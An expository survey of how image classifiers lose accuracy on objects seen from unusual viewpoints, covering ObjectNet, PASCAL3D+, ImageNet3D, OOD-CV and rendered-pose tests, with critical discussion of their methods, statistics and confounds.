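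Cropping leaves the object's pose unchanged, so the accuracy it recovers can't have been lost to rotation or camera angle alone. Much of the original drop came from the object's surroundings or its small size in the image. Cropping doesn't separate these causes, because it removes the background and enlarges the object at the same time. The result is compatible with Barbu and colleagues' view that background matters, but unusual angles alone can't explain the whole drop of 40 to 45 points.

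Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that ObjectNet's objects are strongly concentrated in the middle of the picture, which they attribute to the tall, narrow format of phone photographs. Zooming in on the centre improved the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained model they tested, so a model could do better on ObjectNet just by focusing on the middle. But zooming in lowered the accuracy of CLIP, which seems to rely on some background.

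Taesiri and colleagues also tried 324 crops and sizes of each photograph and counted the photograph as correct if the model got any of them right. This test is very generous, since 324 guesses are enough to name all 313 categories. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36% with the standard crop to 77%, and no ImageNet-trained model reached 80%. CLIP's accuracy rose from 66% to 93%. Better framing therefore helps a great deal, but the ImageNet-trained models still failed on many photographs at every crop and size tried.

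Models built to find objects in crowded scenes also perform poorly on ObjectNet. The 2022 paper *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* adds bounding boxes to ObjectNet and tests two of these models. EfficientDet's average precision, a score out of 100 for both locating and naming objects, was 51.2 on COCO, a standard detection dataset, and 23.9 on ObjectNet. DetectoRS scored 49.1 on COCO and 20.3 on ObjectNet. Clutter alone probably doesn't explain the drops, because COCO's scenes are also cluttered.

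The remaining gap may be partly due to viewpoint, but Borji found other problems while drawing the boxes. Some photographs had the wrong label, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Others were dark, or showed a sock or shovel mostly hidden by a hand. Some categories are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets, or padlocks and combination locks. He didn't count how often each problem occurred, so how much each contributed to the gap is unknown.

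### What recent models score

The best models of 2025 and 2026 are far more accurate than those of 2019. The table combines accuracy figures, in per cent, from *Perception Encoder* (2025), *DINOv3* (2025) and *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The ObjectNet figures are for the 113 shared categories unless the heading gives 313.

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet (313), zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet, linear probe |
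|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| MoE-ViE-H | 85.1 | 87.0 | – | – | – |
| DINOv3 7B | – | – | – | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 g | – | – | – | 87.3 | 66.4 |

Zero-shot scores are now higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean ObjectNet is the easier dataset, because the ImageNet scores cover 1,000 categories, including many similar dog breeds, while the ObjectNet scores cover 113 categories of household objects. Perception Encoder's accuracy is about nine points lower on all 313 ObjectNet categories than on those 113. *Perception Encoder* points out that the usual 113-category version rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's categories.

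The linear probes are closer to the 2019 test because they also learn the categories from ImageNet. For the three strongest models, the difference between the datasets is 9 to 11 points, compared with 40 to 45 in 2019. ObjectNet still separates models with similar ImageNet scores. The older DINOv2 is only about one point behind DINOv3 on ImageNet but almost 13 points behind on ObjectNet. Model size also matters more on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rises by 12.6 points on ObjectNet and 5.8 on ImageNet from the smallest to the largest MoE-ViE model.

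Test photographs may also be in the training data of some recent models, which learn from billions of web images. Barbu and colleagues forbid anyone to tune a model on ObjectNet and put a red border round each photograph so that developers can recognise it. The border is two pixels wide, although the original description says one, so a tester who trims only one pixel leaves part of the border in the picture.

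A model that scores 88% can name common household objects in most amateur photographs, including many that show the object in an odd position. The score is a poor measure of performance at the hardest viewpoints, because it averages over all rotations, rooms and camera angles. If the photographs were spread evenly among the 50 rotations, a model that recognised nothing at one of them would lose at most two points. It is also unclear how close 88% is to the highest possible score. Seven people reached about 95% in a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, but they were naming the objects in a scene rather than giving each photograph a single label.

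## Labelling pose in photographs that already exist

ObjectNet's workers could turn over a chair at home, but large objects such as buses can't be posed by hand. For such objects, researchers usually start with photographs that people posted online for other reasons and label the pose afterwards. These photographs show real vehicles in real streets, but each label can take 15 minutes of human work. Researchers can then use the labels to sort the photographs by viewpoint and compare a model's accuracy between groups.

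### From a photograph to a pose label

A photograph doesn't record where the camera was relative to the object. Annotators recover this by fitting a 3D computer model of a similar object to the picture. Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese (2014), in *Beyond PASCAL*, did so for PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs in 12 categories such as car, sofa and aeroplane. For each object, a hired annotator and the software went through four steps:

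1. The annotator chose the most similar 3D model from a small set, which for cars included a saloon, a hatchback and an SUV. The 12 categories had 79 models in all.
2. The annotator rotated the model until it looked aligned with the object. This gave a rough azimuth and elevation.
3. The software worked out which landmarks on the model, mostly corners, the camera could see from that angle, and showed them one at a time. The annotator clicked on the matching point in the photograph, or noted that something hid it.
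4. The software searched for the pose that brought the model's landmarks closest to the clicks.

The last step minimises

```
Σ ‖ x_i − x̃_i ‖²,   where x_i = K [R | t] X_i
```

Here X_i is the position of landmark i on the 3D model, x̃_i is the annotator's click, and x_i is where a camera with rotation R, shift t and lens properties K would show the landmark. The sum resembles the one in bundle adjustment, but the 3D model supplies the positions of the points, so a single photograph is enough. Because the model has a known front, the result is an angle from the canonical pose, which structure from motion can't provide.

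Xiang and colleagues simplified the camera by fixing its focal length and pointing it straight at the centre of the model, which leaves only azimuth, elevation and distance unknown. Each landmark the annotator clicks gives two coordinates, so two landmarks are enough to solve for all three unknowns. If the annotator could see fewer than two, they used the rough angles from step 2 as the label.

They checked the labels by drawing each chosen model over its photograph at the labelled pose and comparing its outline with one drawn by hand, but they didn't report the error in degrees. The shared area averaged 52.4% of the combined area, ranging from 28.0% for dining tables to 78.4% for buses. Much of the mismatch is unrelated to pose, because the hand-drawn outlines leave out hidden parts and the 3D models only resemble the real objects. Using a randomly chosen model from the same category still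 gave 45.2%. The labels are probably accurate enough to tell a side view from a front view, but differences of a few degrees aren't reliable.

Every label also depends on the same 79 models. Stanford's project page advises against using these models to train 3D reconstruction methods that will be tested on PASCAL3D+, because the models define the correct answers in that test.

PASCAL3D+ has pose labels for 13,898 objects in 8,505 photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older recognition dataset, and for another 22,394 photographs from ImageNet. The labels show that photographers favour certain views. Hardly any sofas appear from behind, because sofas usually stand against a wall, and most televisions face the camera. Labelling more photographs of this kind adds few of the missing views.

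### From 12 categories to 200

*ObjectNet3D* (Xiang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to 100 categories, with 201,888 objects in 90,127 photographs. It is unrelated to ObjectNet, and most of its photographs come from ImageNet. To find the pose, annotators adjusted six numbers by hand instead of clicking on landmarks. These were azimuth, elevation, in-plane rotation, distance, and the two coordinates of the object's centre in the picture. After each change, the software redrew the 3D model over the photograph, and the annotator continued until the model lined up with the object as well as possible.

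This method can describe a tilted camera, which the simplified camera of 2014 could not. It also relies more on the annotator's judgement. A bus fills nearly the same area of the picture from the front and from behind, so the model can overlap it well and still face the wrong way.

*ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides pose labels for more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories. It reuses the categories and photographs of ObjectNet3D, but all the pose labels are new. The 30 annotators had to complete a training course and pass a test before starting. They also rated how visible each object was, so researchers can leave out hidden objects and avoid blaming the viewpoint for failures caused by something in front of the object.

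Ma and colleagues showed human judges both sets of labels for 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. The judges preferred the new label 73.25% of the time on average, from 56% for helmets and teapots to 94% for bicycles and backpacks. The new labels are evidently better, though the comparison doesn't show how many degrees off either set is. Ma and colleagues also left 11 of the 200 categories out of their experiments because the labels weren't yet accurate enough. They list 57,000 objects for ObjectNet3D, far fewer than its creators counted, so the clear advances are in categories and label quality rather than in the number of objects.

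ImageNet3D also adds *cross-category alignment*. A pose label gives an object's rotation from its category's canonical pose, and in ObjectNet3D those poses were inconsistent across categories. For example, the tip of a pencil and the bristles of a paintbrush pointed in different directions, as did the spouts of taps and kettles. Ma and colleagues aligned all 200 categories by hand. Categories that share a part, such as wheels or a push handle, have that part in the same place. Categories with similar shapes, such as fans and Ferris wheels, have the same orientation. Objects with an accepted front, such as refrigerators, are oriented by that front.

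Alignment lets researchers pool results across categories, for example to measure accuracy on all vehicles seen from behind. Without it, an azimuth of 180° could mean the back of objects in one category and the side of objects in another, just as the same azimuth in NORB shows different sides of different toys.

Agreeing on a zero angle across categories also makes it possible to test pose estimation on categories absent from training. ResNet-50 trained on the pose labels of 63 categories came within 30° of the labelled pose for 37.1% of objects in the other 137. It reached 53.6% when its training included those categories.

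### Scoring a pose estimate

The usual score for pose estimation is the share of images with an error below π/6 radians (30°). The error is the angle θ between the predicted and labelled rotations, calculated with the arccos formula.

If a model's errors on four photographs are 5°, 20°, 35° and 175°, its score is 50%. The errors of 35° and 175° count equally as misses, even though the second is nearly a full reversal, so papers often also report the median error or the score at a stricter threshold of π/18, or 10°.

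A random rotation falls within an angle θ of the correct rotation with probability (θ − sin θ)/π, which is about 0.75% for π/6. But most photographs show upright objects from a roughly level camera. A model that always predicted this arrangement and picked only the azimuth at random could be right 17% of the time, which is a more realistic baseline.

Symmetric objects cause trouble for the score. A plain table looks the same from opposite sides, so ImageNet3D's annotators always label the visible side as the front, and they give every bottle an azimuth of zero. A model that hasn't learned this convention can be 180° off on a table without having misread the picture. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, avoid the problem by using the smallest error over all equivalent poses:

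```
d_sym(R_a, R_b) = min over n of d(R_a, R_b S_n)
```

Here d is the ordinary angle between two rotations, and the S_n are the rotations that leave the object looking the same.

Yeasmin and colleagues used photographs of 125 objects that had themselves been modelled in 3D, so they didn't need approximate matches. They tested whether each of 31 vision models produces internal features for a photograph that most resemble its features for renderings in a similar pose. A DINOv3 with 21 million parameters did better on real photographs than a DINOv2 with 1.1 billion.

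The older labels are still in use. *Orient Anything V2* (2026) tests an orientation-estimation model on PASCAL3D+ and ImageNet3D, using the 30° threshold and the median error. Because these test sets usually list one correct orientation even for symmetric objects, the evaluation scores whichever of the model's answers is closest to facing the camera.

None of these scores measures recognition. A model might recognise chairs equally well from every side because its features don't vary with the angle, but then it couldn't predict the angle. To measure viewpoint robustness, a researcher has to group the photographs by pose label and test how well the model identifies the objects in each group.

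### OOD-CV: one unusual factor at a time

*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) builds a recognition test of this kind from PASCAL3D+ and new photographs from the web. Each test photograph is meant to be unusual in only one respect, which can be the object's pose, shape, texture or surroundings ("context"), or the weather. The dataset covers 10 of the 12 PASCAL3D+ categories, leaving out bottles and televisions because the searches didn't find enough unusual ones.

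1. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for a category together with an odd attribute, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman".
2. They removed photographs with no unusual factor and those with more than one.
3. An annotator drew a box round the object, chose a 3D model and marked the matching points. At least two other people checked the result. Five annotators spent about 15 minutes on each photograph, or more than 650 hours on all 2,632.
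4. Three people looked through the PASCAL3D+ photographs and removed any that were too similar to the new ones. Of the 10,665 that remained, 8,532 became training pictures and 2,133 became the ordinary test set.

For pose and shape, Zhao and colleagues also used the existing labels to split the PASCAL3D+ photographs so that training and test poses don't overlap, and then added photographs from the web. "Unusual" therefore means missing from the training photographs. A rear view of a bus would be unusual in this sense if all the training buses faced the camera, even though it would look ordinary to a person.

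They cropped each picture to the object's box, which removes much of the clutter that complicated the ObjectNet results. They then took classifiers already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on the OOD-CV training pictures, and measured top-1 accuracy in per cent:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary | Pose | Shape | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 85.2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
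| with style transfer | 86.4 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 73.6 |
| with AugMix | 87.6 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 75.2 |
| with adversarial training | 83.7 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 72.6 |

The lower three rows show attempts to make the network more robust by altering its training pictures. Style transfer repaints them in artistic styles, AugMix blends them with heavily altered copies, and adversarial training adds small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. AugMix raised accuracy by about 6 points on both unusual texture and weather. None of the methods helped with pose. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the alterations change an object's appearance but not its geometry. The losses on pose, from 0.5 to 2.2 points, are too small to show that the methods do harm.

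Zhao and colleagues also replaced ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), with Swin-T, which uses the newer transformer design. Swin-T did slightly better on ordinary photographs, but over five runs the performance of both models dropped by about the same amount on unusual ones. Results from other datasets conflict on whether architecture matters.

A version of ResNet-50 that estimates pose by sorting images into bins scored 62.4% at the π/6 (30°) threshold on ordinary photographs and 45.2% on unusual poses. Part of this drop comes from how the data were divided. If a range of poses is missing from training, the network has few or no examples for the correct bins, so it can score only by choosing a neighbouring bin less than 30° away. Classification is easier under the same split because the network has still learned the label "bus" from other poses.

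### When pose and context are both unusual

Zhao and colleagues also tested photographs in which two factors were unusual at once. With an unusual pose in an unusual context, ResNet-50 scored 60.7%. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, compare as follows:

```
unusual pose only:      85.2 − 73.8 = 11.4
unusual context only:   85.2 − 78.7 =  6.5
sum of the two drops:                 17.9
both unusual:           85.2 − 60.7 = 24.5
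```

The joint drop is 6.6 points larger than the sum of the separate drops. Multiplying the effects also underestimates it. Accuracy falls to 87% of its ordinary level with an unusual pose and to 92% with an unusual context, so the two together should give an accuracy of about 68%, but the measured accuracy was 60.7%. Perhaps the network relies on the scenery when it can't identify the object, and fails when the scenery is misleading too.

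The size of the excess is uncertain because it combines four measured accuracies, each with its own sampling error. Zhao and colleagues collected 517 photographs for pose and 444 for context. If the joint group is about as large as the context group, the excess has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could account for part of the 6.6 points. However, they tested six pairings of pose or shape with texture, context or weather, and in all six the joint drop exceeded the sum of the separate drops, by 1.4 to 8.0 points. The six results aren't independent, because the pairings share some measurements, but together they make pure chance a less likely explanation.

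A single viewpoint score from a test with ordinary backgrounds may therefore underestimate how often a model fails when an object appears at an odd angle in an odd place, such as a car on its roof in a field.

### How well OOD-CV isolates pose

OOD-CV separates causes of failure better than a comparison of ObjectNet with ImageNet does, but it relies on human judgement that only one factor differs. Annotators decided whether anything besides the pose was unusual in each photograph, and they had no measurement of how typical the lighting, distance or background was. ImageNet-X, by contrast, records many factors for each image.

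Some factors, such as viewpoint and background, are also hard to separate in real photographs. A picture of a motorbike from below probably shows a jump, with sky where the road would normally be. Removing every picture with an unusual background would leave few such views, and those might be unrepresentative.

Even a perfect selection of photographs would leave different objects in the two groups. The motorbikes in the pose group are not the ones in the ordinary group, so the drop of 11.4 points also reflects any differences in model, paintwork and photographer. The classifiers had also been trained earlier on ImageNet, which supplied part of PASCAL3D+. Poses missing from the later training pictures may have appeared in ImageNet, which would make the measured drop too small.

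In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found signs that OOD-CV's weather photographs differ in more than weather. They used an AI image generator to add increasing amounts of snow, rain or fog to pictures of OOD-CV's categories. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training set remained about 95% accurate under light and moderate weather. Its accuracy fell in heavier weather but stayed above the 68% it averaged on the real weather photographs.

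Dünkel and colleagues suggest that image quality, size and noise explain part of the gap, and they point to weather photographs in which the object is also cut off or partly hidden. The comparison doesn't prove this, because generated pictures may be easier to recognise. They didn't test the pose group, but it relies on the same kind of search and manual selection. Adam Kortylewski worked on both datasets, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on OOD-CV.

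The numbers are also too small for conclusions about single categories. OOD-CV has about 52 new photographs per category and factor. At an accuracy of 73.8%, the standard error for one category is

√(0.738 × 0.262 / 52) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The accuracy for a typical category could therefore easily be off by 10 points. The pose group has only 18 buses, which gives a standard error of about 10 points, and the context group has 4 buses.

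The uneven numbers also affect the overall averages. Motorbikes make up 21% of the new pose photographs but 6% of the context ones, and the weather group has no chairs, dining tables or sofas. If some categories are easier to recognise than others, part of the difference between two factors' averages comes from the mix of categories. Weighting the categories equally would correct for this, but the 18 buses would then count as much as the 108 motorbikes.

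### What OOD-CV-v2 adds

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the test set, partly by searching Baidu in Chinese. The larger set has 1,426 objects in unusual poses, or 143 per category on average, which reduces the standard error for a typical category to between 3 and 4 points. The estimate for dining tables, which have 41 examples, is as uncertain as before.

They also added occlusion as a sixth factor by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over PASCAL3D+ photographs. These photographs come from the same source as the ordinary test set, so the occlusion results avoid the differences that a web search introduces, but pasting can't change the viewpoint of a photograph.

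The larger dataset gives quite different results for ResNet-50:

| | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Unusual pose (%) | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| Unusual context (%) | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| Both unusual (%) | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| Sum of separate drops (points) | 17.9 | 26.6 |
| Joint drop (points) | 24.5 | 40.4 |

The joint drop now exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 13.8 points, so the finding that unusual pose and context make each other worse holds up well. The separate effects are less stable. The drop for pose shrank from 11.4 to 7.8 points and became the smallest of the six, while the drop for context nearly tripled. Zhao and colleagues also changed the training settings, but the similar accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests that the new pictures account for much of the difference. A drop measured on OOD-CV therefore depends on the photographs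 selected and is not a general measure of how much an unusual viewpoint reduces accuracy.

The larger test confirms that altering the training pictures barely affects accuracy on unusual poses, since AugMix changed it by 0.1 points. AugMix's gain in accuracy on weather also reappeared, at 3 points, but its gain on texture did not.

The tables in *OOD-CV-v2* are a better source for the new figures than the text, which still quotes the original joint drop of 24.5 points. The pose estimation figures for the original five factors exactly match the earlier ones, so they were probably carried over, although Zhao and colleagues say they reran all the experiments.

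OOD-CV-v2 also includes a test that counts an answer as correct only if both the object's name and its pose are right. With a pose tolerance of 10°, ResNet-50's score fell from 45.6% on ordinary photographs to 5.7% on unusual poses. It named 76.1% of the objects in unusual poses correctly when it didn't have to give the pose, so most of those failures must be errors in estimating the pose.

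## Rendering 3D models in chosen poses

Unlike OOD-CV's photographs, images rendered from a 3D model can show the same object in both ordinary and unusual poses. For example, a bus can appear upright, on its side and upside down under the same lighting. Producing another thousand images takes only computer time.

The problem looks much more serious in one rendered test than in another. Alcorn and colleagues reported that Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of poses, whereas the 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested lost between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points of accuracy when objects were not upright. The difference comes partly from better networks and partly from how each study placed objects in front of the camera.

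### From a 3D model to a prediction

Most 3D models are *meshes*, surfaces made of flat triangles. A *texture*, a picture that the software wraps around the mesh, supplies the colours and markings. A test goes through these steps:

1. The researcher picks a textured model from a category the classifier knows and puts it in its canonical pose.
2. The researcher sets the lights, the camera and the background, and normally leaves them alone from then on.
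3. The software rotates each corner v of each triangle and then shifts it, so that v′ = Rv + T, where R is the rotation matrix and T holds the three position numbers.
4. The renderer projects the triangles onto the image, discards surfaces hidden behind others, and colours each pixel according to the texture and the light.
5. The classifier labels the picture, and the researcher compares the label with the model's category.

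Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every new pose. Some software moves the camera instead of the object. The PyTorch3D tutorial *camera position optimization with differentiable rendering* places a camera 3 units from a teapot, at an elevation of 50° and an azimuth of 0°. A function then converts these numbers into a rotation, R, and a translation, T. The spout points left in the scene's coordinates but appears on the right of the picture, because the camera faces the teapot from the other side. It helps to look at a few pictures before trusting the angle labels.

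Several of these settings can change the result. With an ordinary (perspective) camera, an object appears smaller as it moves away, so a test that varies distance also varies apparent size. *AssetGen* (2026), which describes a generator of 3D models, avoids this in its training pictures by scaling every mesh to fit the same sphere and using orthographic projection, in which apparent size doesn't depend on distance. The pictures therefore lack the perspective of a close-up photograph.

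To test the effect of lighting, Alcorn and colleagues lit their objects from directly above, with an even background light, at three levels of brightness. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst levels. Accuracy is low in any light, as they conclude, but this difference is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%.

The choice of angles also affects what a test covers. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) renders objects from 36 viewpoints in the upper hemisphere, all at a fixed distance, and shifts the viewpoints by 10° to avoid aligned views that hide an object's depth. A test using these images would leave out views from below and some of the hardest side views.

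Alcorn and colleagues instead drew yaw, pitch and roll independently from the full circle, which makes some orientations more likely than others. Suppose a car faces the camera when all three angles are zero. Its nose points within 30° of straight up or down whenever the pitch is within 30° of ±90°, which happens in a third of the draws. Those directions cover only 1 − cos 30°, or 13%, of the sphere. Cars in these near-vertical poses therefore appear about two and a half times as often as they would if every orientation were equally likely.

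### Inception-v3 on 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept 30, one for each of 30 ImageNet categories found in traffic. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd. They kept a model only if it looked real to a person and Inception-v3 recognised it with high confidence.

They then rendered 36 ordinary views of each object. The object stood upright in the centre of the picture, 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, and was rotated through a full circle of yaw in 30° steps. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs. This is weak evidence that the renderings are realistic, because they had used Inception-v3 to help choose the objects.

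For the main test, they chose the rotation, distance and position in the frame at random, and rendered a million pictures of each object at each level of brightness. They used a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet so that scenery could not affect the classification. Inception-v3 correctly classified a median of 3.09% of the pictures per object, with a range from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. The average over the 30 objects is 7.1%, which is fairer to compare with 83.23% because that figure is also an average.

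The wrong answers covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 797 of those categories appeared with a confidence of at least 70%. But some errors were probably mild. The minivan, minibus and beach wagon (an estate car) each scored below 1%, and some of them may have been mistaken for one another.

### How much of the failure is due to size

Alcorn and colleagues noticed that correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera, which suggests that many objects were too small in the picture. Their size can be calculated from the camera settings. At distance d, a camera with half-angle θ captures a strip 2d · tan θ wide. They used θ = 8.213°, so the strip is about 0.289d wide, and an object of width w fills a share w / (0.289d) of the picture's width.

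They give a depth range of 28 units for the main renderer without stating where the camera stood. They set up another renderer to match it, with the camera between 2 and 30 units from the object. Assuming the same distances, an object that just fills the picture at distance 4 shrinks as follows:

| Distance | Share of picture width | Share of picture area | Width in a 299-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
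| 4 | 100% | 100% | 299 pixels |
| 8 | 50% | 25% | 150 pixels |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 75 pixels |
| 30 | 13% | 2% | 40 pixels |

Distances in the random pictures were spread evenly from 2 to 30 units, so 79% of them show the object farther away than any of the ordinary views did. Accuracy on the ordinary views was 84.2% at 4 units and 81.1% at 8, so the object's apparent size hardly mattered within that range. Nobody tested Inception-v3 on the upright objects at 16 or 30 units.

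The object's centre could also lie anywhere in the frame, so the edge often cut off part of the object. If a square object is as wide as the picture, a random position leaves on average three quarters of its width and height visible, or 56% of its area.

Even so, size can't explain everything. Only a seventh of the random pictures fall between 4 and 8 units. If all the correct answers for the median object came from that range, accuracy there would be

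0.0309 / (4/28) ≈ 22%

This is an upper limit, and it is still far below the 83% for upright, centred objects at the same distances. The remaining gap reflects rotation, cropping and differences in rendering. Alcorn and colleagues made the ordinary views with the other renderer, on a white background and under different lights.

A small experiment with balls helps to separate these causes. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random procedure on three footballs, which look much the same from every side, and Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% to 5% of the pictures. The model can evidently recognise a football that is small or off-centre, although the ball's black-and-white pattern may be easier to make out at a small size than the details of a van. A volleyball and a table-tennis ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, but many of the wrong answers were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

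The most direct evidence on rotation comes from a test that changed one pose number at a time. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had recognised. They replaced one of the six numbers with 100 random values, kept the other five, and recorded how often the answer became wrong and how small a change was enough. The medians were:

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
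|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Rotation therefore makes most answers wrong even when the object stays the same distance from the camera. Moving the object nearer or farther lowers accuracy about as much as pitching or rolling it.

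These figures come from starting poses spread across the whole pose space, where correct answers are rare and often have wrong ones close by, so they don't mean that turning an upright car by 10° usually defeats the classifier. In the ordinary views, which covered a full circle of yaw, Inception-v3 still recognised upright objects 83% of the time.

The 97% figure is thus correct for the poses Alcorn and colleagues sampled, which include distant and partly cropped objects. The experiment doesn't give the share of *orientations* at which Inception-v3 fails on an object of normal size, though that share is probably large for 2018-era classifiers.

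### Other models and real photographs

Alcorn and colleagues then tested whether other networks failed on the same images. For each object, they took 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misclassified a median of 99.9% and 99.4% of these images per object, respectively.

AlexNet also misnamed 99.67% of random poses, so its failures on the selected poses are only weak evidence of a shared weakness. The wrong labels are more informative, because ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 on 27.7% of the pictures and AlexNet did so on 10.1%, far more than chance would produce among 1,000 categories.

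The comparison with YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them, includes a better control. On 13 objects that it was trained to detect, YOLOv3 was right on 81.0% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had recognised confidently and 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Poses that are hard for one network clearly tend to be hard for the other, even though the two have different tasks and training data. Distance may still explain some of this overlap, since the poses that Inception-v3 recognised tend to place the object near the camera.

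To check the renderings, Alcorn and colleagues found web photographs of 17 more objects for which they had matching 3D models, such as a particular Mercedes. They erased the object from each photograph, rendered the model in its place and adjusted the pose by hand until the two pictures matched. Inception-v3's top answer was the same for both pictures in 71% of 56 pairs and different in the other 29%, so rendering alone often changes the answer, even when the pose matches.

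They also collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered the objects in the same poses. When the photograph looked unusual, Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings. When it looked like a typical ImageNet picture, the model recognised about 45% of the renderings, so the renderings were sometimes easier than the photographs. Because the set contains only photographs that Inception-v3 got wrong, it can't show whether the model recognises some unusual poses in photographs but misses them in renderings. Such cases would make a rendered test underestimate the model's performance on photographs.

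Finally, they filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found frames from strange angles that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. Such failures therefore happen with real objects, but these examples don't measure how often.

### ObjectPose: the same size, one axis at a time

Abbas and Deny built their ObjectPose dataset with Alcorn and colleagues' software but removed much of the variation in size and position. They centred each object and chose a suitable distance for it by hand. They then turned it around one axis at a time in steps of 2°:

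```
17 objects × 3 rotations × 3 backgrounds × 180 angles = 27,540 pictures
```

Two of the three backgrounds were photographs that suited the object, such as a road for a truck, and the third was plain grey. The 1,683 pictures within 10° of upright became a separate set for measuring ordinary accuracy.

The three rotations differ between objects because Abbas and Deny used only those that produce unusual poses. A truck turning on the road looks normal from any side, for example, so they left out yaw and used pitch and two rolls from different starting positions. Average accuracy on ObjectPose would be higher if it included every way of turning an object.

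On average, the 38 networks scored 29.5 points lower on the unusual poses than on the upright ones. Accuracy was lowest at 90° for every network and partly recovered towards 180°, so upside-down objects were easier to recognise than objects turned on their side or end. This may be because, seen from far away, a half turn about an axis perpendicular to the line of sight only flips an object's outline, while a quarter turn replaces it with the outline of another side, such as the roof of a truck.

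Objects may also be harder to recognise when their length is hidden. Ollikka and colleagues noticed that many of the rotated objects people misnamed after a brief glimpse, including a corkscrew and a violin, had their long axis pointing at the viewer.

Most networks did only slightly worse on these out-of-plane rotations than on in-plane rotations. The best networks handled in-plane rotation well at all angles but still lost accuracy when an object showed an unfamiliar side. Training on rotated pictures can teach a network to handle in-plane rotation, since software can easily turn a flat picture, but turning a photograph can't reveal parts of the object that it doesn't show, such as the roof of a truck.

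Larger models did better if they also had more training data. Networks trained on ImageNet's million or so images scored low, those trained on a version with 14 million images did better, and those trained on hundreds of millions or billions did best. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop, at 14.5 points. A version with 66 million parameters and the same training images did no better than many networks trained on far less data. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion images and had up to 645 million parameters but did no better than Noisy Student, so scale isn't the only factor. CLIP also scored lower than expected for a model trained on 400 million images, perhaps because Abbas and Deny tested it without further training on ImageNet's categories.

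Noisy Student named a forklift correctly in all 100 combinations of roll and pitch that Abbas and Deny tried. Some of its errors on other objects are excusable. It called a hammerhead shark a tiger shark in poses that hid the hammer-shaped head, and a person would probably make the same mistake. It also called a cannon at 90° a harp, which is harder to excuse.

Abbas and Deny then brought back the variation they had removed, using grey backgrounds throughout:

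| Condition | Effect on accuracy across the 38 networks |
|---|---|
| Rotation about three axes at once | 6 to 16.5 points lower than with one axis |
| Rotation about three axes and random size | 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for upright objects |

Shrinking the objects alone, while keeping them upright, severely reduced most networks' accuracy, although the best networks lost little. This supports the view that small size explains part of Alcorn and colleagues' result. Even Noisy Student reached only 75% accuracy when both size and rotation varied.

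For most networks, a simple product predicted the combined effect:

P(correct when rotated and small) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small)

Rotation and size seem to affect recognition more or less independently, so a network that recognises 60% of rotated objects and 50% of shrunken ones would get about 30% right when an object is both. A rendered test that mixes them can therefore produce a very low score even if neither change does severe harm by itself. In OOD-CV, by contrast, unusual pose and unusual surroundings together did more harm than the product of their separate effects predicted.

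### The reality gap

Researchers usually check a 3D model by testing whether a classifier recognises it from ordinary viewpoints. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time within 10° of upright. Ollikka and colleagues made a similar check to judge whether errors came from the viewpoint or from the artificial look of the pictures. The five networks they tested scored from 91.1% to 100% on objects tilted by up to 10°.

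Such a check covers only the surfaces visible in those pictures. An artist making a bus for a video game has more reason to spend time on the sides and front than on the axles and exhaust. If the underside is a flat grey sheet, the upright bus passes the check, but the overturned bus lacks details that a photograph would show. The classifier then loses accuracy because of the flawed 3D model, and the benchmark counts that loss as an effect of the pose.

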